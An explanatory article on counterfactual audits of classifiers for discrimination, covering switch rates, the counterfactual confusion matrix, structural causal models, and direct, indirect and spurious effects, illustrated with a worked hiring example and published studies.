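# Counterfactual audits of classifiers: switch rates (PSR and NSR), nested counterfactuals and path-specific effects

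## What a counterfactual audit asks

A counterfactual audit tests an automated classifier for discrimination. A classifier is a program that takes in facts about a person and returns a yes-or-no output, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or investigate them for fraud. The auditor chooses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and asks for each person whether the output would have been different if that attribute had been different. The question is counterfactual because it supposes something contrary to fact, for instance that a woman who applied for a job had been a man.

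Two numbers commonly summarise the answers. The Positive Switch Rate (PSR) is the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one. The Negative Switch Rate (NSR) is the share of people with a positive prediction who would have had a negative one. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) defines both. The auditor's path specification determines which flips these rates count. For example, a woman's work history might have been different had she been a man, and the count depends on whether the auditor lets it change along with her sex.

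### Group rates and single decisions

The more familiar fairness tests compare groups. Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives positive outputs to the same share of each group, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where A is the protected attribute and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for a positive output. Equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), holds when these shares are equal among people with the same true outcome. In lending, this means that applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of applicants who would default.

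Group measures such as demographic parity need only counts, which explains much of their appeal. But as Carey and Wu note in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), they offer guarantees only to the "average" member of a group, not to any individual. A lender could pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group.

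A gap between groups is also hard to interpret. In the 1970s, an analysis of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley showed that men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a small model of the case in which gender may influence the choice of department, and both may influence admission. The gap then equals α + λβ, where α is the advantage the admissions office gives men for being men, λ is the extra probability that a man applies to a science department, and β is the extra probability of admission there. The real data are compatible with α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, in which case the whole gap runs through the choice of department. But the gap would also be 14 points if α = 0.14 and λ = 0, with the office marking women down in every department, so the admission rates alone can't distinguish the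 two explanations.

Anti-discrimination law has long dealt with the treatment of individuals. Under one formulation of disparate treatment, which Plečko and Bareinboim take as a starting point, a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared better. This is hard to establish because nobody observes the same applicant as both a woman and a man.

### Structural causal models

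To answer such a question, an auditor needs an account of what causes the facts about a person. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors (written U) with a probability distribution over them, and an equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its direct causes and the background factors.

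The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and how far someone has turned the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph, which must contain no loops. The graph holds less information than the equations, because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level but not how much. A missing arrow makes a stronger claim than an arrow does, because it rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one that may turn out to be nil.

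An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. Suppose the knob is on high and somebody sets the flame to low by other means, say by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because intervening on the flame changes its effects and not its causes. If there had been no intervention, someone who saw a low flame would reasonably guess that the gas was low.

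Two kinds of variable in the graph are important for audits. A mediator, written W, is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the prediction, like the choice of department at Berkeley. A confounder, written Z, is a common cause, here usually of the protected attribute and the prediction, and can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. Both appear in Plečko and Bareinboim's discussion of the courts of Broward County, Florida, whose software classed non-White defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White ones. They treat earlier offences and the degree of the charge as mediators, since race may influence them through policing and other factors. They treat age and sex as confounders. Race does not cause a person's age, but background factors may link the two, and age may well affect the risk prediction.

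### One applicant, step by step

An invented hiring classifier is enough to show the whole calculation. It receives an applicant's sex A (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience W. Two equations describe the situation:

W = U + 2A

Ŷ = 1 (accept) if W + A ≥ 6, and Ŷ = 0 (reject) otherwise

U stands for everything other than sex that determines a person's experience. It is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, for both women and men. For the same U, a man has two more years of experience than a woman. The classifier also adds a point for being a man. The graph has no confounder, but it has a direct arrow from sex (A) to Ŷ and a path from A to Ŷ through experience (W), which makes experience a mediator.

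A woman gets the job only if U = 6, and a man gets it if U is 3 or more. The acceptance rates are therefore 1/6 and 4/6, and demographic parity fails by a wide margin. (Equalized odds does not apply yet, since the example includes no true outcome such as later performance in the job.)

The classifier rejects a woman with four years of experience because 4 + 0 is less than 6. Would it have accepted her if she had been a man? *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows Pearl in answering such questions in three steps.

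1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to work out the background factors. Since W = 4 and A = 0, the first equation gives U = 4.
2. Action: intervene on the protected attribute. Set A = 1 and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again with the same U. Experience becomes W = 4 + 2 = 6, the total becomes 6 + 1 = 7, and the classifier accepts.

Her prediction flips from negative to positive, so she counts toward the PSR. But the flip depends on letting her experience change. If the auditor changes only the entry for sex and keeps her experience at four years, the total is 5 and the classifier still rejects her. Pinto and colleagues call this the "naive" approach, in contrast to a "greedy" one that lets every feature related to the group change. Both results are valid, but they answer different questions, so a switch rate is incomplete unless the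 audit states which question it asked.

Looking for a man with the same record can't replace the causal model, because his background factor U differs from hers. A man with four years of experience has U = 2, since two of his years come from being a man, and the classifier rejects him too. Anyone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that sex made no difference to her. Kusner and colleagues stress that people who share the same visible features but differ in the protected attribute will usually differ in their background factors too, so they are not each other's counterfactuals.

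The same arithmetic works when a positive output is the bad one. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical tax authority that predicts benefit fraud, so a switch to positive would be an accusation. The scenario comes from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a personal background term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background term is 0.2, and his income would have been 0.7 if he were an immigrant. The auditor then checks whether the predicted probability of fraud, which is 0.2 for the real Bob, stays similarly low for the immigrant Bob with the lower income.

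In both examples, the known facts determine the background factors exactly. Often, though, several values of U fit the same record. Abduction then assigns a probability to each of those values, so the counterfactual prediction is also probabilistic.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this procedure into a criterion. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would receive with the protected attribute set to a, and X for the person's other recorded features. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute value a,

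P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every alternative value a'. Both sides describe the same people, namely those who really have features x and attribute a. Only the supposition differs. The hiring classifier fails at once: for women with four years of experience, the probability of acceptance is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

The criterion is stricter than requiring the average effect of race to be zero, which a classifier could satisfy by treating half the population much worse because of their race and the other half much better. But the definition compares probabilities, so when a record does not fully determine U, flips in opposite directions could in principle still cancel among people with identical records.

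Removing the protected attribute from the inputs does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. If the hiring classifier ignored sex and accepted everyone with at least six years of experience, it would still reject the woman with four years but accept her had she been a man, because she would then have six. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that sets prices by car colour alone. Aggressive drivers cause more accidents and prefer red cars, but members of one racial group also buy red cars more often without driving any worse. The insurer therefore overcharges that group even though it never uses race. In a linear model, adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness, because colour and race together reveal how aggressive the driver is.

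A prediction is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only things the protected attribute does not affect. In the hiring example, that means U, so a rule that accepts anyone with U of at least 4 would be counterfactually fair. But the employer does not see U and would have to calculate it as W − 2A. The rule would then use the applicant's sex to remove the effect of sex, which is hard to reconcile with a legal doctrine that prohibits decision-makers from using the attribute at all.

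### What the auditor has to work with

Some auditors can run the classifier on any input. Others, such as an outside researcher or a rejected applicant's lawyer, may have only a table of past decisions.

An auditor with access to the classifier can enter a record for a man with four years of experience, then one for a man with six, and compare the predictions. In the audits of Valério and colleagues, a causal model generates the counterfactual record and the classifier makes a prediction for it. Access to the classifier lets the auditor find out how it treats any given record, but not which record to enter. The six years came from the equation W = U + 2A, which is a claim about the labour market, not about the classifier.

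A table of decisions gives an auditor less information, because it may lack the cases needed for a comparison. In the hiring example, it contains women with one to six years of experience and men with three to eight. To find out how changing only the entry for sex would affect the decision on a woman with two years, the auditor would need the decision on a man with two years, but no such man applied. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders often have only the score, the true outcome and the group, because neither the program nor its training data are public. They constructed two situations that look identical in such data. In one, the best-predicting score uses the protected attribute directly, along with a feature such as a driving record. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which itself predicts the outcome. Any test that uses only score, outcome and group must give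 the same result for both.

Even a full table and the classifier together can leave an individual's counterfactual undetermined. Suppose that men's experience were W = 9 − U, with women's unchanged. Men would still have three to eight years in equal proportions, so the table and the program's answers would be the same, but individual counterfactuals would change. Under the original equation, a rejected woman with five years of experience would have had seven as a man, and the classifier would have accepted her. Under the alternative, she would have had four, and it would still have rejected her. The classifier would still have accepted the accepted woman with six years under the original equation, but would have rejected her under the alternative.

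It is hardly plausible that the most experienced women would have been the least experienced men, and an auditor can reasonably reject a causal model that implies this, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the data. The method of Pinto and colleagues uses no structural equations and instead builds in an assumption that rules out such reversals. For numerical features, it assumes that a person would have the same rank in the other group's distribution, so a woman with high testosterone for a woman becomes a man with high testosterone for a man. This assumption is reasonable in many settings.

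*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* distinguishes three levels of causal information (observations, the results of interventions, and counterfactuals) and proves that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher one. Plečko and Bareinboim note that most fairness analysts have only observations. Experiments would not fully determine the counterfactual answers either, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same experimental results. Kusner and colleagues therefore regard the untestable part of a causal model as conjecture, which the analyst should state openly and revise when new measurements contradict it.

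## Positive and negative switch rates

To summarise an audit's counterfactual predictions, Pinto and colleagues adapt the confusion matrix, the standard table that compares a classifier's predictions with the true outcomes. Their Counterfactual Confusion Matrix instead compares each person's original prediction with their counterfactual one. Both switch rates are calculated from this matrix.

### The four cells

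| | Counterfactual prediction positive | Counterfactual prediction negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Original prediction positive** | Consistent positive (CP) | Switched to negative (SN) |
| **Original prediction negative** | Switched to positive (SP) | Consistent negative (CN) |

Every person falls into exactly one cell. The PSR and NSR follow directly from the counts, as does an overall switch rate, which divides all the switches by the whole group:

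PSR = SP / (SP + CN)

NSR = SN / (SN + CP)

Switch rate = (SP + SN) / (CP + CN + SP + SN)

The PSR has the same form as the false positive rate in a confusion matrix, and the NSR has the same form as the false negative rate, but both use the original prediction in place of the true label. The original prediction may be wrong, so a flip does not show which of the two predictions was better.

In the hiring classifier from the previous section, a woman's total is U and a man's is U + 3, because he has two extra years of experience and one extra point. The classifier accepts totals of 6 or more. Someone with U = 6 would be hired as a man or as a woman, someone with U = 1 or 2 would not be hired as either, and someone with U = 3, 4 or 5 would be hired only as a man.

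| | CP | SN | SP | CN | PSR | NSR | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, had they been men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 | 0 | 3/6 |
| Men, had they been women | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/6 |

The switch rate is the same for both groups, so it doesn't show who benefits, but the PSR and NSR do. The same three values of U produce both 3/4 and 3/5, and the fractions differ only because the classifier accepts four of the six men and rejects five of the six women. The difference therefore doesn't mean that men would lose more than women would gain.

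These rates let experience change along with sex. If the auditor changed only the entry for sex, the women's PSR would fall to 1/5 and the men's NSR to 1/4.

### From flips to the positive rate

Together the two rates determine how a group's share of positive predictions would change. The original positives are the people in CP and SN, and the counterfactual positives are the people in CP and SP, so the number of positives changes by SP − SN. Since SP is the PSR times the number of negatives, and SN is the NSR times the number of positives, dividing by the size of the group gives an identity:

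P(Ŷcf = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1) = PSR × P(Ŷ = 0) − NSR × P(Ŷ = 1)

Here Ŷcf is the counterfactual prediction. For the women, the right-hand side is 3/5 × 5/6 − 0 = 1/2, so their acceptance rate rises from 1/6 to 4/6. For the men, it is 0 − 3/4 × 4/6 = −1/2, so their acceptance rate falls from 4/6 to 1/6.

The identity cannot be used to recover the PSR and NSR from the net change in the positive rate. If a classifier gives half of a group a positive prediction, and the PSR and NSR are both 40%, then 40% of the decisions flip but the positive rate stays at 50%. An auditor who looks only at the net change would miss these flips.

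### Earlier ways of counting flips

The matrix dates from a 2023 workshop paper by Carreiro, Pinto and colleagues, but researchers were counting flips before that. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They used an image generator to add or remove features such as makeup and beards, then checked whether the prediction changed. They first measured the average signed change in the prediction, which is the left-hand side of the identity above. That average doesn't show how many predictions flip, so they also measured the PSR and NSR, under other names, by counting flips to "smiling" among faces first classed as not smiling, and the reverse.

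*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) compares people with counterparts from the other group. It finds the counterparts by optimal transport, which pairs the two groups so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The auditor then sorts the people whose prediction differs from their counterpart's into two "flipsets". The names are the reverse of Pinto and colleagues'. The positive flipset holds people who have a positive prediction and whose counterparts have a negative one, so it corresponds to the SN cell. Black and colleagues prove that under exact one-to-one matching the two flipsets are the same size if and only if demographic parity holds. This follows from the identity, because the counterparts then make up the whole other group.

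They also showed that a classifier can hire two groups at similar rates while treating many individuals differently from their counterparts. In an invented dataset with two features, work experience and hair length, a classifier designed to equalise hiring rates hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. Yet 1,215 of the women were hired when their male counterparts were not, and 715 were rejected when their counterparts were hired, so nearly a fifth of the women were in one flipset or the other. The rejected women in these pairs tended to have short hair, because the classifier was using long hair as a proxy for being female.

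The *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* in Amazon Web Services' machine-learning software compares each member of the disadvantaged group with the most similar members of the other group. It subtracts the flips in one direction from the flips in the other and divides by the size of the disadvantaged group. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so this formula would give only −0.05 on Black and colleagues' counts.

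A different measure starts from the decision instead of the protected attribute. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) alter a rejected loan applicant's details, such as income and length of employment, until the classifier approves the loan. A second classifier then predicts the applicant's sex from the altered record. Their Counterfactual Flips measure is the share of altered records for which the predicted sex has changed. If a woman's record has to look like a man's before she gets the loan, that suggests bias, but it doesn't show what would have happened had she been a man.

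*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses the overall switch rate under the name Counterfactual Disparity.

### Reading the rates

The rates are informative only when the auditor reports them separately for each group and each direction of change. In the hiring example, every flip favours men, but pooling the women and men gives a PSR of 3/7, an NSR of 3/5 and no net change in the positive rate, so the classifier appears to respond erratically to sex.

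The auditor also has to know whether a positive prediction is good or bad for the person. In the hiring example, the men's high NSR indicates an advantage, because they would lose jobs if they were women. Black and colleagues ran FlipTest on Chicago arrest data, using a classifier that predicted involvement in a shooting and that they had deliberately biased by making it rely on drug arrests. Of the 3,683 Black people it classed as high-risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it classed as low-risk, an NSR of 35%. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people it classed as low-risk had white counterparts it classed as high-risk. Here the high NSR indicates a disadvantage, because a positive prediction is bad for the person.

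The interpretation of the PSR also reverses when a positive prediction is unfavorable. Valério and colleagues trained several classifiers on the Broward County court records to predict reoffending. For one of them, 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black, on average across the causal graphs considered. A high PSR here counts against the classifier's treatment of Black defendants, the group these people hypothetically join, whereas in hiring it counts against the treatment of the group people already belong to.

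Medical diagnosis fits neither pattern, because a positive prediction helps a patient who is ill and may harm one who is not. For such cases Pinto and colleagues propose an extended matrix, which splits each of the four cells according to whether the original prediction was correct. It yields four further rates:

- True Positive Switch Rate (TPSR): the share of correct positives that switch to negative.
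- False Positive Switch Rate (FPSR): the share of wrong positives that switch to negative.
- True Negative Switch Rate (TNSR): the share of correct negatives that switch to positive.
- False Negative Switch Rate (FNSR): the share of wrong negatives that switch to positive.

The names are easy to misread because "positive" describes the prediction a person ends up with in "PSR" but the one they started with in "TPSR". The PSR is therefore a weighted average of the TNSR and FNSR, and the NSR is a weighted average of the TPSR and FPSR.

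In the hiring example, suppose that applicants do the job well if they have at least five years of experience and badly otherwise. The classifier then correctly rejects the women with one to four years and wrongly rejects the woman with five. If they had been men, it would have accepted two of the four it correctly rejected (TNSR = 1/2) and the one it wrongly rejected (FNSR = 1). Pinto and colleagues consider flips in correct predictions more alarming than flips in incorrect ones. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but in hiring the woman with five years has the strongest complaint, since she would have done the job well and was rejected because of her sex.

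Each further split leaves fewer people in the denominator. In this example, the men's FPSR is undefined because the classifier wrongly accepts no men. Even a basic rate can depend on very few people. The women's NSR covers only the one in six women who get the job, so in an audit of twelve women it would depend on two people, and a single flip would move it from 0 to 50%.

The rates also depend on the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a group whose scores all fall from 90% to 55% in the counterfactual case. With the usual threshold of 50%, no predictions flip, so the NSR is zero despite the large drop. A fall from 51% to 49%, however, counts as a full flip. They therefore recommend also reporting the typical size of the change in score, measured as the square root of the mean squared difference, which would be 0.35 in the first example.

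### How the 2024 paper generates counterfactuals

These rates need a counterfactual record for each person. Pinto and colleagues build these records from each feature's distribution. The analyst first decides which features may change. For a numerical feature, the method matches ranks between the two groups, as described earlier, but only among people with the same true outcome.

For yes-or-no features, the method first removes impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. It then compares how common the person's current value is in the two groups, again among people with the same outcome, and flips the value if the proportions differ by at least 0.5. After a flip, it can repeat the comparison for the remaining features. Finally, it can discard records that lie too far from the rest of the data.

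The method is quick and needs no causal graph, and the paper describes it as less strict than a purely causal approach. Its results can differ greatly from those of a causal model. In the hiring example, we still assume that good performance requires five years of experience. For the rejected woman with four years, the structural equations give six years as a man, and the classifier accepts her. Rank matching compares her only with men who performed badly, none of whom has more than four years, so her experience stays at four and the classifier still rejects her. Across all the women, the PSR is 3/5 with the structural equations and 1/5 with rank matching.

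The difference arises because the method holds the true outcome fixed. It assumes that she would have performed badly as a man too, whereas in the causal model the extra experience would have made her good at the job. Holding the outcome fixed also requires knowing it, so Pinto and colleagues' generator can only be used where true outcomes are available. Their basic matrix does not need true outcomes, which they count as an advantage for systems already in operation.

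The rule for yes-or-no features can also produce odd results. Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women with a given outcome have some condition. The difference is 0.6, so the published formula flips every man's entry. The share of men with the condition becomes 20%, the same as for women, but these are exactly the men who didn't have it before. If the shares were 60% and 20%, the difference would be 0.4 and nobody's entry would change.

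The most important difference from a causal model is that the method uses correlations regardless of their source. A feature that the analyst allows to change will change even if it differs between the groups only because of a common cause.

### One classifier, several rates

Pinto and colleagues tested their method on public records of patients examined for coronary artery disease. They audited one classifier, for which a positive prediction means disease, using two sets of counterfactual records. One set came from their own generator and the other from a generative adversarial network (GAN) based on the FlipTest code. A GAN trains one neural network to produce artificial records and another to distinguish them from real ones. In both sets, only features plausibly linked to sex could change.

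| | Pinto and colleagues' generator | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Men, had they been women: NSR | 54.0% | 31.7% |
| Men, had they been women: PSR | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Women, had they been men: PSR | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Women, had they been men: NSR | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With both generators, the classifier is less likely to predict disease when the record is a woman's. The generators give different estimates of how often this happens, and for men the estimates differ by 22 percentage points.

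The paper favours its own generator over the GAN, partly because that generator altered an electrocardiogram feature that the GAN never changed and that is reportedly a better guide to risk in men than in women. But the paper's figures suggest that the GAN's records are more realistic in one respect. The classifier detected disease in 87% of the men who had it. With those men's records changed to female, it would detect disease in about 43% of them using the paper's generator and about 68% using the GAN. Among real women with the disease, it detected 73%. The rates for artificial and real women need not match exactly, because many features kept their male values, but the GAN's rate is much closer. The NSR of 54.0% may therefore be due in good part to unrealistic records.

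After the classifier was retrained with the counterfactual records added to its data, the men's NSR fell from 54.0% to 8.6%, but their PSR rose from 1.4% to 18.1%. By the identity, predictions for about 6% of the men now flipped in each direction, so the men's positive rate would barely change even though nearly 12% of their predictions still flipped. The test also used the generator that had supplied the extra training data, and a classifier can become consistent on one generator's records but not on another's.

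The second test used records of heart surgery patients, with smoking as the attribute and complications after surgery as the positive prediction. The classifier did not receive smoking status as an input. When every feature was allowed to change, the PSR for smokers, had they been non-smokers, was 24.7%. But because 88% of the smokers were men, turning a smoker into a non-smoker also made the record more like a woman's. For example, it tended to lower the patient's weight, even though smoking itself is associated with lower weight.

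To remove the correlation, they added an opposite-sex version of each patient to the data and generated the smoking counterfactuals again. The PSR rose to 55.3%, although the classifier and its accuracy were the same in both audits.

The new figure may not be right. The published rates imply that the classifier predicted complications for about 49% of the smokers. By the identity, it would have predicted them for about 60% of the same people as non-smokers using the first set of artificial records, and about 77% using the second. It predicted complications for about 52% of the actual non-smokers. Smokers and non-smokers differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap, but faults in the artificial records could too.

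These results show that a switch rate depends on the counterfactual records as well as the classifier. Replacing the records can double the rate. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can introduce its own bias. A finding is more credible when different generators produce it, as they do for the direction of the sex difference in the heart disease data. Comparing two classifiers on the same records is also safer than quoting a single rate, although unrealistic records may affect one classifier more than the other.

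### How many flips to expect anyway

Some predictions flip for reasons largely unrelated to the protected attribute. Black and colleagues measured this by training a GAN to match two samples from the same distribution. With enough data, an exact matching would produce no flips, but 167 predictions flipped in one direction and 148 in the other, each about 3% of the data. They used an unusually complicated classifier to magnify any errors.

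Flip rates can be much higher for images. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) used a causal image generator to produce 16 versions of each chest X-ray, with different combinations of age and sex. A classifier for detecting fluid around the lungs, which had not been deliberately biased, had an average flip rate of 14.3%. Training on data distorted to link sex with the disease raised the rate only to 15.8% at the strongest setting, and a similar distortion for age raised it to 17.4%. The initial 14.3% could reflect real sensitivity to age and sex, flaws in the images, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their measures depend on how realistic and causally valid the generator is.

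Switch rates are easier to interpret with a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the flips were not evidence that the model was particularly sensitive to gender. The same kind of comparison did detect a clear gender bias when the task was to infer people's occupations from short biographies.

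## Nested counterfactuals and the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity

The women in the hiring example have a PSR of 3/5 if their experience changes along with their sex, and 1/5 if only the entry for sex changes. Researchers write the second case as a nested counterfactual, which is a counterfactual with another one inside it. Auditors can use the same notation to split the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates into a part that comes from the classifier's use of sex, a part that comes through experience, and a part that sex does not cause.

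### One counterfactual inside another

W(a) is the value the mediator would take if the protected attribute were a. Ŷ(a', W(a)) is the prediction if the attribute were a' but the mediator had the value it would have had under a. The attribute can't be both a and a' at once, so the two values must go to different parts of the model. The classifier receives a', and the equation for the mediator receives a. If both parts receive a, the nesting makes no difference, and Ŷ(a, W(a)) equals Ŷ(a).

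For the rejected woman with four years of experience, Ŷ(1, W(0)) is the decision she would have received had she been a man with the experience she has as a woman. Her total would again be 5, and the classifier would still reject her. Ŷ(0, W(1)) is the decision she would have received as a woman with the experience she would have had as a man. Her total would be 6 + 0 = 6, and the classifier would accept her.

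The six equally common kinds of women in the example come out as follows.

| Background factor U | As she is, Ŷ(0) | Only the sex entry changed, Ŷ(1, W(0)) | Only experience changed, Ŷ(0, W(1)) | Both changed, Ŷ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 3 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 4 | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| 5 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
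| 6 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Share accepted | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |

No experiment on the woman herself could show what is in the two middle columns. If someone could have made her a man from birth, she would have had a man's career and six years of experience. To hold her experience at four years, the experimenter would need to know how much she would have had as a woman, and could learn that only by leaving her a woman. Shpitser and Pearl describe the general obstacle in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, which is that nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them.

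An experiment on her record is much easier. Her real experience is W(0), so an auditor with access to the classifier can enter her real record with the sex changed and read off Ŷ(1, W(0)). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the general method, in which the experimenter changes the value that some mechanisms receive and leaves the original for the others. The method doesn't help with Ŷ(0, W(1)), because the experience she would have had as a man has to come from the causal model.

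### Natural and controlled effects

A simpler way to isolate the classifier's use of sex is to give everybody the same number of years of experience. The controlled direct effect is the change in the prediction when the attribute changes and the mediator stays at a value the analyst chooses. In the hiring example, the effect depends on the level of experience chosen. It is 1 at five years, where the extra point for men changes the decision, and 0 at every other level.

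The natural direct effect instead keeps each person's mediator at the value it would have had under the starting value of the attribute. For the women it is 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6, because one woman in six has the five years at which the extra point matters. In simple models without confounding, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is under the attribute's starting value.

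The idea comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how much of an exposure's effect on disease runs through an intermediate variable. They showed that the usual method, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers. Even a trial in which each person receives both exposures in turn cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Their "pure" direct effect is the same quantity as the natural direct effect.

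In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) defined the direct effect for structural models of any form and gave a matching definition of the indirect effect. The indirect effect had been harder to define because an analyst can block an indirect path by holding the mediator fixed, but a direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl instead left the attribute at its starting value and set the mediator to the value it would have had under the attribute's other value. For the women, this natural indirect effect is the change from Ŷ(0) to Ŷ(0, W(1)), which raises their acceptance rate from 1/6 to 3/6.

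A natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, because the treatment causes headaches, and the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin present is therefore not zero, but the natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated, and the treatment would fail without it.

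Pearl prefers the natural version for analyzing discrimination. He quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". He takes "the same" to mean the qualifications this person actually had, not a level the court assigns to everyone.

Some statisticians distrust natural effects because they suppose one value of the exposure for the outcome and another for the mediator. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) point out that, without further assumptions, the natural direct effect does not match any randomised experiment on the exposure, the mediator and the outcome, so an analyst could be wrong about it without any such experiment revealing the mistake. In *An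 Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins and Richardson, 2020), they avoid this problem by splitting the treatment into components that somebody could in principle change separately. In hiring, the components might be the sex stated on the application form, which is easy to change, and the influence of sex on a career, which is hard to change.

Another alternative is the interventional effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) lists it among the measures that need no nested counterfactual, because it compares feasible ways of setting the mediator. For instance, an analyst could assign women levels of experience drawn at random from the men's. The effect shows how a group's acceptance rate would change, but not whether a particular applicant's decision would flip, so it is of little use for measuring a switch rate.

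### Splitting the gap between two groups

Direct and indirect effects are both consequences of the protected attribute, so neither captures a difference between groups that comes from a common cause of the attribute and the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires on education alone, in a society where educated people are less likely to be religious. In their simulation, the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points, but the direct and indirect effects of religion are both zero. The whole gap is spurious because it comes from education, which affects both religion and hiring.

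The hiring example needs a small change to include a spurious part. Suppose that all the male applicants come from a region where everyone picks up one more year of experience, whatever their sex, and that all the female applicants come from elsewhere. Region is then a common cause that links sex and experience among the applicants. Men's U now runs from 2 to 7 and women's still runs from 1 to 6. The classifier accepts 5/6 of the men and 1/6 of the women, so the gap is 4/6. (If men had moved to the region because they were men, region would be a mediator, and the extra year would belong to the indirect effect.)

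Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects for such cases. Below, a is the starting value of the attribute, a' is the other value, and g is the group whose members the calculation is about:

DE(a → a' | g) = P(Ŷ(a', W(a)) = 1 | A = g) − P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = g)

IE(a → a' | g) = P(Ŷ(a, W(a')) = 1 | A = g) − P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = g)

SE(a → a') = P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = a') − P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = a)

The counterfactual direct effect (DE) and counterfactual indirect effect (IE) are Pearl's natural effects averaged over the members of one group instead of the whole population. Averaging by group matters when the groups differ in background factors, because the same change may then flip more decisions in one group than in the other. The counterfactual spurious effect (SE) compares two groups under the same value of the attribute, so the attribute's own effects cannot explain any difference between them.

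To decompose the gap, start with the women as they are and change one thing at a time until only the men are left.

| Whose acceptance rate | Rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Women as they are | 1/6 | |
| The same women, with the sex entry changed | 2/6 | 1/6 (direct) |
| The same women, with their experience changed too | 4/6 | 2/6 (indirect) |
| Men as they are | 5/6 | 1/6 (spurious) |

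The intermediate rates cancel, so the three changes must add up to the gap of 4/6. This holds for any classifier and any causal model. It also explains an odd feature of the published formula, which Zhang and Bareinboim call the causal explanation formula:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a') − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = DE(a → a' | a) − IE(a' → a | a) − SE(a' → a)

The indirect term goes backwards, from a' to a, and has a minus sign because an indirect effect, as defined above, keeps the classifier's input at the starting value. In the table, the classifier already receives "man" when the women's experience changes, so the indirect effect must start from "man" to keep the input there. It measures the fall from 4/6 to 2/6 when experience drops back to a woman's level. This effect is −2/6, and subtracting it gives the rise of 2/6. The spurious term is similarly reversed because it compares the two groups with the attribute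 set to "man" for both.

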